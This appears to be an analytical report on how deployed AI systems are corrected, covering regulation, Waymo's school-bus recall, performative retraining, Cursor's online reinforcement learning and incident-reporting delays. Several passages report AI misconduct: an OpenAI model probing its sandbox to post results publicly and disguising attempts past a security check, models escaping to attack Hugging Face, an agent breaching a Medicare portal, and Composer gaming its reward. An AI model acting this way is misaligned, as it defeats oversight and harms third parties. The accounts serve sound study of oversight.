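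The EU AI Act takes a similar approach for high-risk systems, though these rules don't yet bind providers in practice. A provider must carry out a new conformity assessment, the formal check that a system meets the act's requirements, after a *substantial modification*. This is a change that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment and that affects the system's compliance or changes its intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in use, the act expressly provides that changes to the system and its performance don't count as substantial modifications if the provider determined them in advance and recorded them in the technical documentation.

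| Change after release | FDA, with an authorised plan | EU AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining that follows the plan and passes its tests | No new submission | No new assessment if the first one covered the change |
| Minor unplanned correction with no significant effect on safety or compliance | No new submission | No new assessment |
| Unplanned change that significantly affects safety (US) or affects compliance (EU) | New submission | New assessment |
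| Unplanned change of purpose, such as using an alert for adults on children | New submission | New assessment |

The two systems differ in who agrees to the planned changes. The FDA reviews an American manufacturer's plan. Under the AI Act, providers of most stand-alone high-risk systems, such as hiring software, assess their own systems, so they also judge which future changes their assessment covers. An outside body helps assess some systems, including many medical devices. Under the act, a deployer who substantially modifies a high-risk system also takes on the provider's duties, which may discourage hospitals and employers from correcting systems themselves.

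Both sets of rules work best for problems that people expect. A provider can plan to retrain the alert as patients get older, but it is unlikely to have planned to add heart medicines to the inputs before a pharmacist explained why they mattered. Changes of goal are also likely to need a new review, since an FDA plan should keep the device within its intended use. The quickest route is therefore available mainly for single-loop corrections. Outside scrutiny justifies the longer wait for other changes, provided that people can limit the harm in the meantime.

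### OpenAI's pause and restart

In 2026, OpenAI corrected a model that only its own staff were using, without needing a regulator's permission. The model could work on one problem for very long periods and had disproved a conjecture in geometry. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026) describes behaviour that the company's tests before deployment had missed.

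In one case, the model had instructions to post its results only to Slack, the company's messaging service, but the rules of the public benchmark it was working on called for participants to post theirs to GitHub, a public website for software. The model spent an hour looking for a weakness in the barrier between its test environment and the internet, found one and posted the results publicly. Earlier models had given up at that point. In another case, a security check blocked the model from obtaining other systems' private solutions to a problem, and the model disguised its next attempt to get past the check.

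OpenAI paused internal use of the model, turned the observed failures into new tests, and trained the model to remember its instructions better during long sessions. It also added a monitor that follows a whole session, because a series of steps can lead to a bad result even if each step looks acceptable. The monitor can pause the session until a user has looked at it. OpenAI also gave users a better view of what the model was doing.

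To test the monitoring, OpenAI recreated a few of the situations in which the model had misbehaved. OpenAI reports that the new safeguards caught considerably more of the unwanted actions and missed only low-severity ones. The company then restored limited access. It said it had seen no serious attempt to get round the safeguards in the several weeks since.

This is an unusually complete account of a feedback loop, from observing a problem to putting a check into use. OpenAI built the model, used it, judged how serious the failures were and decided to restart, so the information did not have to leave the company. But OpenAI gave no numbers for the improvement, and it acknowledged that the model would not always repeat its earlier behaviour in the recreated situations. The weeks without a serious incident are also weak evidence if OpenAI relied on the new monitor to detect one.

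The severity ratings are also open to question. One miss that OpenAI rated as low-severity was a command that would have tried to stop every process the model was allowed to stop on a machine. The command timed out before it ran. Another reviewer might have rated this near miss higher because of what could have happened. OpenAI's reassurance also covers only internal use of this model, not other settings such as the test environment from which OpenAI's models escaped that same month to attack Hugging Face.

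### Waymo and the school buses

Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving car company, also controls most of the feedback loop. It develops the software and owns the cars, so it can update the whole fleet without asking owners to visit a garage. But outsiders could see the results on the road, and they disputed the company's view that it had solved the problem.

Drivers in the United States generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm, because children may be crossing. In autumn 2025, some of Waymo's cars stopped or slowed for such buses but then drove on too early. Waymo gave its account in *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which it filed with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA).

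The cause was an interaction between old and new software. Waymo had long designed its cars not to obstruct buses and other priority vehicles. A release dated 20 August, which reached most of the fleet in mid-September, changed how the software predicted what other road users would do. As a result, a car waiting for a school bus could wrongly calculate that it was in the bus's way and drive on. Engineers who examined only the older feature would have found that it had worked without this fault until the new release.

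| Date | Event | Who acted |
|---|---|---|
| 22 September 2025 | First known case, found through field monitoring | Waymo |
| 17 October | Investigation opened after media reports | NHTSA |
| October | Cause found and correction written | Waymo's engineers |
| 30 October | Decision to release the correction outside the normal schedule | Waymo's Field Safety Committee |
| 5–17 November | Staged release to all affected cars | Waymo |
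| 2 December | Decision to issue a recall | Waymo's Safety Board |
| 10 December | Recall report for 3,067 vehicles | Waymo |

These cases involved no collisions, so the US crash-reporting order would not have brought them to the regulator's attention. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), which opened the investigation, cites media reports as the reason.

The school district in Austin, Texas, had meanwhile collected video from its buses. In a letter of 20 November it listed 19 violations and asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road when children were travelling to and from school. Five of the violations had occurred after Waymo wrote to the district on 5 November about its software updates, according to Transport Topics' *3,000 Waymo Taxis Recalled After School Bus Passing Problems*. These five violations don't prove that the correction failed, because the update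 was not fully released until 17 November, and some cars may still have had the old version.

Later violations are harder to explain away. On 1 December, a Waymo car passed a bus that had been stopped with its red lights flashing for nearly a minute, according to the district's account in Fox Business' *US investigating Waymo after footage captures self-driving cars*. Waymo issued its recall after this, but the remedy was the update it had finished installing in November, so the recall put the correction on record without adding anything to the cars. By mid-January, the district had counted 24 violations, School Transportation News reported in *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses*.

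One of the January cases had a different immediate cause. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents and recommends safety measures, describes it in a preliminary report, *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026). On 12 January, a Waymo car without passengers was the first vehicle to stop for a school bus in Austin. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

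Here a person could have prevented the violation but instead made it possible. Correcting how the software predicts a bus's movements would not have helped. Waymo might have to change what remote assistants see, how it trains them, or whether one mistaken answer is enough to let a car pass. The safety board has not yet determined the cause.

NHTSA had already asked Waymo about remote assistance in a letter of 3 December, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025). It asked how Waymo had learned of each incident, what had caused it and whether the company had restricted any cars afterwards. It also asked for every relevant design change since March 2020, including the reason for the change and the software versions before and after. A provider can answer such questions only if it keeps records at every step of the loop. Waymo faced fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day if it did not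 respond fully.

The district and Waymo also disagreed about the goal. Waymo said its updated cars did better around school buses than human drivers and declined to suspend service, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). It had some reason to make this comparison, since its chief safety officer told CBS News, in *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*, that human drivers in Austin had committed more than 10,000 school bus violations a year. The district wanted every car to obey the law at every bus. A few remaining violations could be acceptable by Waymo's standard but not by the district's, and better software alone can't settle which standard should apply.

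Waymo did restrict its service a year later, over a different fault. In November 2026 it halted freeway driving across the United States, after cars had entered construction zones and California had barred them from its freeways. It was still working on a correction at the time, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. The Austin district had asked for an interim measure of this kind.

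The investigation files show that violations continued after the first correction. On 6 November 2026 NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the remedy was adequate, and said that most of the incidents it had identified occurred after the remedy's completion date, 17 November 2025. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026 (The Straits Times, *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*).

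Both statements can be true, and neither shows how well the correction worked. The period after the update was much longer than the period before it. If there were 100 incidents, 40 in the eight weeks before the update was complete and 60 in the 50 weeks after, most would have come after the update even though the rate had dropped from five a week to about one. Months without citations are also inconclusive, because schools close in summer and the police don't see every violation. A proper check would compare the share of school-bus encounters that ended in a violation before and after each change. NHTSA asked Waymo in December 2025 how often each car had encountered a stopped school bus, which is the figure needed for this comparison. NHTSA is also investigating the causes of the later incidents in its new inquiry and has not yet reached a finding.

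## Retraining on data that the system itself has shaped

Waymo's engineers had to learn why their cars drove past school buses before they could write a correction. Retraining can change a model's behaviour without anyone finding a cause, because an algorithm fits the model to newer data. This saves time and works well when the new data show how the world has changed. But operational data also show the effects of the system's own decisions, and a model that learns from them can get worse while its test results improve.

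### The retraining cycle

Suppose the provider of the hospital alert retrains its model every three months. It collects the latest patients' readings and labels them with each patient's outcome. *Validation is not enough*, which followed four AI systems in clinical use, reports that labels arrive within hours or days in acute care but take weeks for diagnostic and imaging systems. An algorithm then trains a candidate model on the labelled records, and engineers compare it with the current model on records that neither has trained on. Someone with authority over the design approves or rejects the candidate, and the provider releases it if it is approved. The new version then influences the next batch of records.

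| What starts the cycle | Advantage | Risk |
|---|---|---|
| A schedule | Staff can plan the tests and the approval | A sudden change may wait months for a correction |
| A drift alarm | The provider retrains only when something seems to have changed | The system itself may have caused the change |
| Every new batch of data | The model can follow changes within hours or days | People have little time to examine each version |

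More frequent retraining doesn't always help. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction* trained a model on emergency patients from 2016 and 2017 and ran it on records from the next six years. Its score for ranking patients, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, averaged 0.875 without retraining, 0.893 with retraining every six months and 0.892 with retraining every three months. Because this was a simulation on past records, the predictions couldn't affect what happened to the patients, as they can in a working hospital.

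### A warning that prevents what it predicts

Suppose 40% of patients with a certain pattern of readings get worse if no doctor comes early, and only 10% if one does. The first version of the alert learned from records made before the hospital had an alert. It estimates the risk at 40%, which is above its threshold of 20%, so it pages a doctor.

Three months later, the records show that only 10% of these patients got worse. The retrained model therefore estimates their risk at 10% and sends no pages, and in the next quarter 40% of such patients get worse. The next version is trained on that quarter's records and starts paging again. If the hospital sees 100 such patients a quarter, about 30 more of them get worse in each quarter without pages.

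Comparing the two versions before release would not prevent this. On the latest records, the old version seems to overestimate the risk fourfold, while the retrained version is exactly right. The better the alert works, the more the comparison appears to favor the retrained version, which stops sending it.

Alerts in real hospitals change how clinicians treat patients. *Monitoring machine learning (ML)-based risk prediction algorithms* (2022) notes that after hospitals introduced TREWS, an early-warning system for sepsis, clinicians were more likely to order antibiotics and ordered them sooner. Nobody can observe what would have happened to the treated patients without the antibiotics.

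The opposite effect is also possible. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (2026) describes self-fulfilling loops, in which decisions based on a model confirm its predictions. Its example is a model that predicts death. If doctors withheld treatment from patients with a high predicted risk, more of them would die, and the next model would predict death for such patients with even more confidence.

In other cases the outcome is missing altogether. An employer learns how well people work only if it hires them. If hiring software wrongly ranks carers low, almost no carers will appear in the next training data as good employees, so retraining can't correct the mistake.

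### When repeated retraining settles down

Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, worked out what happens when a provider keeps retraining on such data. They call a prediction performative if it influences the outcome it is about. In their notation, θ stands for the model's parameters, and D(θ) for the distribution of inputs and outcomes that results when people use that model. The function D is called the distribution map. Each round of retraining finds the best model for the data that the previous version produced:

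θₜ₊₁ = the θ that minimises the average of ℓ(Z; θ), with Z drawn from D(θₜ)

Here Z is a case and the loss ℓ measures how wrong the model is about it. A model is performatively stable if retraining on its own data gives back the same model. Perdomo and colleagues proved that retraining converges to a single stable point if

ε < γ / β

The sensitivity ε limits how much the data can change for a given change in the model. The loss curves by at least γ as the parameters change, and β limits how much its slope can change for a given change in the parameters or the data. In each round, the distance to the stable point shrinks to at most εβ/γ of what it was.

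The hospital alert is an example if doctors come progressively sooner as the estimated risk rises. Suppose that when the model estimates a risk of θ, the share of patients who get worse is 0.4 − εθ, or zero if that is negative. If the loss is the squared error, γ equals β, so retraining converges when ε is below 1.

| Version | Estimated risk, ε = 0.5 | Estimated risk, ε = 1.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17.0% | 17.0% |
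| 2 | 31.5% | 14.5% |
| 3 | 24.3% | 18.3% |
| 4 | 27.9% | 12.6% |
| 5 | 26.1% | 21.1% |
| 6 | 27.0% | 8.4% |
| 7 | 26.5% | 27.4% |
| 8 | 26.7% | 0% |
| 9 | 26.6% | 40.0% |
| 10 | 26.7% | 0% |

With the weaker response, the estimates settle at 0.4/1.5, or about 26.7%. With the stronger one, there is a stable point at 16%, but the first version's error of one percentage point grows by half in every round until the estimates swing between 0 and 40%.

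The alert with a fixed threshold has no stable point. A doctor comes only when the estimate passes 20%, so a tiny change in the model can have a large effect on patients. Perdomo and colleagues give a similar example in which retraining alternates between 1 and 0 forever. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) points out that retraining can quickly become unstable when the distribution map is not continuous. This matters because many systems act only when a score passes a threshold.

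Convergence doesn't guarantee a useful model either. The stable estimate of 26.7% correctly predicts how often patients get worse when doctors respond to the alert. But a doctor who reads it as the risk of doing nothing will underestimate that risk, which is still 40%. The model would pass every accuracy test and still give the doctor the wrong reason to intervene or not, so stability is not enough to satisfy the tracking condition.

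A provider could instead look for the model with the smallest error on the data it produces itself, which Perdomo and colleagues call performatively optimal. This can be morally worse. In their example of a coin whose bias depends on the prediction, the optimal model exaggerates the bias, because a stronger prediction makes the outcome more one-sided and so easier to predict. Choosing a model of people's behaviour in this way would favour models that make people more predictable.

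### Newer results on convergence

*Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (Hardt, 2026) shows that retraining can converge even when the model's influence is strong. The method adds a penalty δ for large predictions and assumes that part of the outcome doesn't depend on the model. In the simplest version of the theory, retraining converges when the strength of the influence is below 1 + δ. With a penalty of 1, the second alert in the table would settle at a prediction of 11.4%, but about 22.9% of patients would then get worse. The predictions would be stable but consistently too low.

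Such a model still ranks patients correctly if doctors respond to all of them in the same way, but it may not if doctors respond more strongly to some. Patients who benefit most from an early visit would then look safer than they are.

Hardt also found a way to use three successive versions of a model to calculate what the risk would be without the model's influence. In the second alert, the estimate fell by 2.5 points, from 17% to 14.5%, and then rose by 3.75. The ratio of these changes, −1.5, measures the doctors' response, and 14.5 + 1.5 × 17 gives the original 40%. No patients have to go without the alert, but the method assumes that the response is linear and that nothing else changes between versions. If a bad flu season begins during that time, the calculation cannot separate the flu's effect from the doctors' response.

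Keeping older data in the training set can also help. *Tight Lower Bounds and Improved Convergence in Performative Prediction* (2024) proves that using data from more than one earlier version can make retraining converge in more cases. If the second alert were trained on equal amounts of data from the last two versions, its estimates would settle at 16% instead of swinging. A study of hospital data cited in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) found that retraining on the full history was more robust than updating on recent data alone. But old records become less relevant as patients and treatments change, so a provider that retrains on all of them will be slower to correct for drift.

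### Predictive policing and the urn

Police departments have used software that predicts where crime will happen and sends officers there. The officers record the crimes they find, and these records go back into the software. *Runaway Feedback Loops in Predictive Policing* (Ensign, Friedler and colleagues, 2017) models this process with an urn of red and black balls that stand for recorded crimes in two areas. Each day someone draws a ball and puts it back, and its colour determines which area the only officer goes to. If the officer finds a crime there, another ball of that colour is added to the urn.

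If crime is equally common in both areas, the software never learns this. The long-run split of patrols is random, and the balls in the urn at the start determine how likely each split is. With one ball of each colour, every split is equally likely. If crime rates differ even slightly, the area with more crime eventually gets all the patrols. Ensign and colleagues give an example with rates of 10% and 11%, where the fair split would be 48 to 52.

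The reason is that the officer finds crime only where the software sends him. If n(A) and n(B) are the numbers of balls and λ(A) and λ(B) the crime rates, the share of new balls that belong to area A is

λ(A) n(A) / [λ(A) n(A) + λ(B) n(B)]

The correct share would be λ(A) / [λ(A) + λ(B)]. The formula counts past patrols as if they were evidence of crime.

The result describes the very long run. If an urn starts with 100 balls of each colour and the rates are 10% and 11%, the second area gets twice as many patrols as the first only after about 300,000 recorded crimes, ignoring chance. The process is faster when the rates differ more or when old records are dropped sooner. Ensign and colleagues ran their model with estimates of drug crime in Oakland, California, and gave each ball a 1% chance of disappearing each day. A fair split would have sent 56.7% of patrols to the busiest area and the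 rest to the second busiest. Over 1,000 simulated days, the model moved towards sending all patrols to the busiest area.

Reports from residents reduce the problem because they don't depend on where the police go. If these reports count as much as crimes that officers discover, the urn formula gives the busiest area about 60% of patrols. This is much closer to 56.7%, but the calculation assumes that residents everywhere report crime equally reliably.

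Ensign and colleagues' correction discards some of the discovered crimes before they reach the software. It drops a larger share of records from areas that the police were more likely to visit. Suppose 900 of 1,000 patrols go to area A and 100 to area B, and each patrol has a 10% chance of finding a crime. The police record 90 crimes in A and ten in B. Dropping 90% of the records from A and 10% of those from B leaves nine from each, so the areas correctly appear equal. However, this discards 82 of the 100 records. Weighting the records instead of dropping them would avoid much of this waste.

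The correction also worked in a one-year simulation of PredPol, a commercial program, although PredPol's predictions remained noisy. A police department could apply the correction without the provider's help, because it doesn't require access to the program's inner workings. But it relies on officers discovering crime at its true rate wherever they go. If they stop more people for the same behaviour in one area, the corrected software will still predict more crime there.

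### Hospital models after one round of retraining

Vaid, Sawant and colleagues measured the effect with medical data in *Implications of the Use of Artificial Intelligence Predictive Models* (2023). They used records of 130,000 intensive care admissions in New York and Boston to simulate what would have happened if doctors had acted on models' predictions. The models predicted death or acute kidney injury within five days of admission, according to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023). Nobody knows how often doctors follow such advice or how well the treatment works, so the researchers varied both.

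| Scenario | Result |
|---|---|
| A hospital uses a model that predicts death, then retrains it once | The model loses 9–39% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses a kidney model, then builds a new model that predicts death | The new model loses 8–15% of its specificity |
| A hospital uses both models at once | Each reduces the other's effective accuracy by 1–28% |

Specificity is the share of survivors for whom a model correctly raises no alarm. Vaid and colleagues compared the models at a setting where each still caught 90% of deaths, so the damage appeared as more false alarms. A model that started with a specificity of 80% would raise 180 false alarms among 900 survivors, and about 460 after losing 39% of that specificity.

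The second scenario is the hardest for a hospital to manage. The team building the new model may not know that another model has influenced their data, and the kidney model's provider has no reason to tell them. Good records inside one company's feedback loop won't solve this, because the influence passes between different companies' systems.

Vaid and colleagues concluded that no method of updating seems to work in all cases. Their study covers only yes-or-no predictions from tables of intensive-care data, and the wide ranges show that the results depend heavily on what doctors do. The study establishes that retraining can cause harm of this size, but not how often it does so in real hospitals.

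Later work suggests that standard tests can miss the damage. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* describes a study in which repeated updates could raise the rate of false alarms even when the usual measure of ranking looked stable. *Bias Mitigation for AI-Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems* (2025) similarly reports that researchers have used a single round of data to test most methods for reducing bias. Such tests can't show what happens after several rounds.

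### Coding assistants that retrain within hours

Some companies now retrain models on usage data many times a day. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jain, 2025) describes a model in the code editor Cursor that suggests a programmer's next edit. The model handles over 400 million requests a day, and Cursor trains it by reinforcement learning on which suggestions people accept. Releasing a version and collecting the data for the next training step takes one and a half to two hours.

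In a simplified form of the reward, an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance of acceptance is p, the expected reward for a suggestion is

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25

so the model does best by making suggestions only when p is above 25%. The new version made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. Together these figures mean that the total number of accepted suggestions rose by only about 1%. The main gain was that users saw fewer suggestions they didn't want. Jain's account mentions no test between training and release.

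Cursor does describe checks for Composer, its model for longer programming tasks. In March 2026, Jackson, Trapani and colleagues reported in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that a new version can go out as often as every five hours. Cursor turns users' reactions into rewards, updates the model and tests it, then releases the new version if the tests show no significant decline. In a comparison run on real users, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied replies fell by 3.13%.

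The training also rewarded two kinds of behaviour that nobody wanted:

- Composer sometimes has to call tools, for example to read a file. Cursor had discarded all examples with an invalid call, so a broken call on a difficult task could never lower the reward. The model learned to produce them. Cursor corrected this by counting broken calls as failures.
- Part of the reward depended on the quality of edits, and a clarifying question involved no edit. The model began to ask questions instead of making risky changes. Cursor noticed through monitoring that the model was editing less and changed the reward.

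In the first case, the model learned the wrong lesson because of what was missing from the data, as with the carers who were never hired. People found both faults and changed the reward, which retraining alone would not have done. Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with on real users than in a simulation. This is true when users notice the trick, and programmers can at least run the code to see whether it works. But user ratings helped train GPT-4o to flatter people who liked being flattered.

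Frequent releases also make a slow decline easy to miss, as month-by-month comparisons do in monitoring. At one release every five hours, a company makes about 34 a week. If it tests each version only against the previous one and can't detect a loss of less than 0.2 percentage points, a model could lose almost seven points in a week while every version passed. Comparing each version with a fixed older one as well would let the company detect the decline.

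Both accounts come from the company, and neither states that a person approves each version. A programmer usually loses a few seconds to an error in a suggested edit, so automatic release may be acceptable there. A hospital that copied this schedule would release new versions before it knew what had happened to many of the patients.

### Remedies and their costs

The most direct remedy is to leave some cases outside the system's influence. *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management* (2024) argues that safe updating needs current data from patients whose doctors did not see a risk score. These patients, called a hold-out set, receive ordinary care, and their outcomes show the risk the model is supposed to estimate.

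Withholding an alert from a hold-out set of patients can do serious harm. Suppose the hospital alert prevents one death per 1,000 patients and 5% of patients get worse. A hold-out set of 5,000 patients would provide about 250 examples of worsening, with five additional deaths expected. A set of 1,000 would reduce the expected additional deaths to one but provide only about 50 examples, and the resulting model might serve every later patient less well. *Holdouts set for safe predictive model updating* (2022) treats the choice of size as a trade-off between harm to patients in the hold-out set and a worse model for later patients. An ethics committee and the patients should decide whether patients bear the risk at all.

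Randomised exploration spreads the burden more thinly. The system occasionally makes a choice at random and records the probability of that choice, so that engineers can later weight the results correctly. For example, an employer could interview a few randomly chosen applicants whom its software ranked low. If one in ten of them would do the job well, five interviews have a 41% chance of finding at least one, and 20 have an 88% chance. Each of these interviews takes a place from a higher-ranked applicant. A random patrol or code suggestion does little harm, but a hospital could justify random alerts only for patients about whom doctors are truly unsure.

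Hospitals can record the system's influence without withholding help from anyone. Vaid and colleagues recommend that hospitals track which patients a prediction has affected. A useful record would include the model's estimate, who saw it and what they did next. Training only on untreated patients can still make a model inaccurate, because these patients differ from the rest. Suppose 30 of 100 patients with the same readings would get worse without treatment. Doctors treat the 60 who look sickest, and four of the other 40 get worse. A model trained on those 40 would estimate the risk at 10% instead of 30%. The records help only if they also include the doctors' reasons for treating.

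Human approval of each release can catch what automatic tests miss, if the reviewer looks at more than accuracy. In the alert example, a clinical lead who saw that the new version would stop paging doctors about a whole class of patients could ask why. She would find the answer in the treatment history, which the accuracy figures leave out. She would also know what she was releasing, as the tracing condition requires. This is harder with a machine that keeps learning on its own.

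However, approval takes time. If a careful review took four hours, 34 releases a week would need more than three full-time reviewers, and people who approve that many versions may stop looking closely. A provider could let small changes through automatically and require a person to approve any version that changes decisions for more than a set share of any group. It could also release less often, which did not reduce accuracy for the hospital admissions model.

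The evidence on this is thin for medical systems. *Considering the missing science of retraining and maintenance in medical artificial intelligence* argues that academic medicine has no systematic science of retraining. Evaluation is also difficult because earlier patients' outcomes change the model that guides later patients' treatment. *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction* (2025) proposes a statistical method for such cases, but the method assumes that patients and clinicians can't systematically alter the model's inputs to influence treatment.

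### Feedback loops in Article 15 of the EU AI Act

Under Article 15 of the AI Act, which Hannes Snellman's *CHAPTER III* reproduces, providers of high-risk systems that continue to learn after release must develop them to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence the inputs for future operations. Providers must also address any such feedback loops with suitable mitigation measures. A recital in the AI Act Explorer adds that post-market monitoring is key to dealing with the risks of these systems.

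The article does not specify a remedy, so a provider could choose a hold-out set, random exploration or something else. This flexibility makes sense, because the drawbacks of these remedies differ so much between a hospital and an employer. But the article also gives no method for showing that the risk is as low as possible, and a test on a single round of data would not be enough.

The rule's scope is uncertain too. The alert in the example doesn't learn while it runs, and the provider replaces it with a retrained version every three months. On a narrow reading, it therefore doesn't "continue to learn". Yet its predictions shape its training data just as they would if it updated itself every night. The word "biased" raises a similar question, because successful treatment makes the alert's estimates wrong without any prejudice against a group. A reading that fits the rule's purpose would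 cover both periodic retraining and this kind of error.

Even once Article 15 binds providers in practice, it will not cover most coding assistants, because they are not high-risk systems. Some of the fastest retraining loops now in use will therefore be exempt.

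## What happens when feedback is slow or absent

Cursor can deploy a corrected coding model within hours, but most corrections take weeks or months, and some systems give their designers no way to learn of problems. Meanwhile, the faulty system keeps doing harm, so even an excellent correction may come too late for most of the people it was meant to help.

### The four parts of the loop delay

Suppose a city uses software to screen benefit claims, and a fault makes it wrongly stop ten payments a day. Only 5% of the people affected report the mistake, and the provider opens an inquiry after five reports. The loop delay then has four parts:

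- *Occurrence to notice (T₁).* One report arrives every two days on average, so five reports take 10 days.
- *Notice to diagnosis (T₂).* Engineers need 20 days to find the cause.
- *Diagnosis to tested revision (T₃).* Writing and testing a correction takes 30 days.
- *Revision to full adoption (T₄).* The city's offices take another 30 days to install it.

If the software does harm at a constant rate of h a day, the harm before correction is

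H = h × (T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + T₄)

If ten people a day wrongly lose a payment and the delay is 90 days, 900 people are harmed. If the city makes reporting so easy that half of them report the mistake, it receives ten times as many reports as before. Five reports then arrive within one day rather than ten days, but the other 80 days of the delay remain, so the total falls by only a tenth, to 810.

The result is very different if the city stops using the software as soon as the inquiry opens.

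| | 5% report the mistake | 50% report it |
|---|---|---|
| The software keeps running | 900 harms | 810 harms |
| The city suspends it when the inquiry opens | 100 harms | 10 harms |

Better reporting cuts the harm by 10% if the city doesn't suspend the software and by 90% if it does. A city that can't or won't suspend it would prevent more harm by speeding up the work after notice, which takes 80 days. Halving that time would prevent 400 harms, even if only 5% of people reported the mistake.

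Suspension causes harm too, because the caseworkers who then decide claims by hand also make mistakes. If they wrongly stop two payments a day, that adds 160 harms over the 80 days, and the totals in the bottom row rise to 260 and 170. The city should suspend the software as long as the caseworkers do less harm than it does. A hospital could easily reach the opposite conclusion. If its alert misses some patients but catches many others, switching it off could lead to more deaths than the fault does, and extra bedside checks for the affected patients would be a better interim measure.

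The formula simplifies in two ways. First, harm usually falls gradually while offices install the correction. If the old version disappears at a steady pace over the last 30 days, those days count as about 15, and the total is 750. Second, the harm to each person can grow with time. Someone who loses one payment may borrow from a friend, but may lose their home after three months without payments. Counting people then understates the harm from a long delay.

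### Correcting too fast

A provider that reacts quickly to old figures can make a system swing from one error to the opposite one. Suppose a fault makes the ambulance software send 20 unnecessary ambulances a day more than the agreed level. Each Monday the provider adjusts the threshold, but the hospitals' diagnoses arrive late, so its figures describe a week that ended two weeks earlier. If it removes a fraction k of the excess in those figures, the excess e changes from week to week as follows:

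eₜ₊₁ = eₜ − k × eₜ₋₂

| Week | Excess if the provider removes all of it (k = 1) | Excess if it removes a quarter (k = 0.25) |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 20 | 20 |
| 4 | 0 | 15 |
| 5 | −20 | 10 |
| 6 | −40 | 5 |
| 7 | −40 | 1.3 |
| 8 | −20 | −1.3 |
| 9 | 20 | −2.5 |
| 10 | 60 | −2.8 |
| 11 | 80 | −2.5 |

With k at 1, the provider solves the problem in week 4 but keeps correcting, because the old figures still show an excess of 20. By week 6 the software sends 40 too few ambulances a day, and people with real emergencies have to wait. The swings then get larger, whereas with k at 0.25 they die out.

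If the figures lag by d weeks, such corrections settle only when k is below 2 sin(π / (4d + 2)). The limit is 1 for a lag of one week, 0.62 for two weeks and 0.35 for four. The provider could also make the full correction once, then wait until the figures covered a week after the change before correcting again. In this example, that would have kept the excess at zero from week 4 on.

Noisy figures cause a similar fault even when they arrive without delay. The statistician W. Edwards Deming illustrated this in *Out of the Crisis* (1986) by dropping marbles through a funnel at a target. Someone who moves the funnel after every drop to correct for the last miss scatters the marbles more widely than someone who leaves it alone. If the weekly excess varies at random by about 10 ambulances, a provider that fully corrects for each week's figure increases that variation to about 14.

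The provider should restrict a harmful system quickly and redesign it more slowly. A restriction gives engineers time to find out whether the problem is real, and it is usually easy to lift if the alarm was false.

### The Medicare portal

On 18 June 2026 an OpenAI agent researching public spending on medicine gained access to non-public files on an Australian government website. The site publishes statistics on Medicare, the country's public health insurance. OpenAI found the breach in a review it began after its models attacked Hugging Face in July, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* sets out day by day the emails and text messages released in parliament on 23 November, which show how long each stage of the delay lasted. The dates below are in Australian time.

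| Stage | Dates | Length |
|---|---|---|
| The agent enters the portal; OpenAI's security team records the breach | 19 June to 12 August at the latest | Up to 54 days |
| OpenAI emails Services Australia, the agency that runs Medicare | 10 September | At least 29 days more |
| Services Australia confirms the weakness and takes the portal offline | 15 September | 5 days more |

The weakness in the portal stayed open for 88 days after the agent first used it, and OpenAI had known about it for at least a third of that time. Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, told a parliamentary inquiry that OpenAI had wanted to understand more of the facts before informing people. Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* reports him saying that the company had learned it was better to inform people "even with partial information". He also agreed that the breach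 might never have become known if the company had not written.

The government also lost time. OpenAI had sent its email to an address for security tips from the public, where staff found it about 36 hours later. The Prime Minister's office and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear of the breach until 19 September. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese criticised OpenAI's delay but also wanted investigators to find out why the government's own systems had failed to detect the intrusion, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

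The direct harm seems to have been small. OpenAI said the agent had reached aggregate health statistics and internal file names, and that the company had found no evidence of access to patient records. But nobody was watching for a breach when this one happened, so nothing in the timeline suggests that anyone would have noticed a more harmful one sooner.

In September, ministers said that the agent's contact with other Australian government sites had been normal and involved only public information. OpenAI has since confirmed that its agents accessed data on at least five federal and state government websites, some of it non-public. It has also told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents in which its agents acted in ways nobody intended.

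OpenAI officials had also known for weeks about its agents' use of a German wiki before a Reuters story led the company to acknowledge it, according to Citizen Digital's *OpenAI acknowledges 'wiki incident' and need for more transparency*. OpenAI said the industry lacked a clear standard for reporting such behaviour.

On 10 November the Australian government accepted all 18 recommendations of a review of the Medicare incident, though it did not publish the review's findings. One recommendation, quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Australia AI Incident Reporting After OpenAI Medicare Breach* (2026), is to "consider mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting". HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the government also plans a regulator that can impose penalties, and that companies reporting on time can expect some protection from them. The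 length of the reporting period is still unclear. According to Computertrends' *Austrália zpřísňuje dohled nad umělou inteligencí po průniku agenta OpenAI*, the government plans to introduce the legislation in 2027, and until then companies decide for themselves whether to disclose such incidents.

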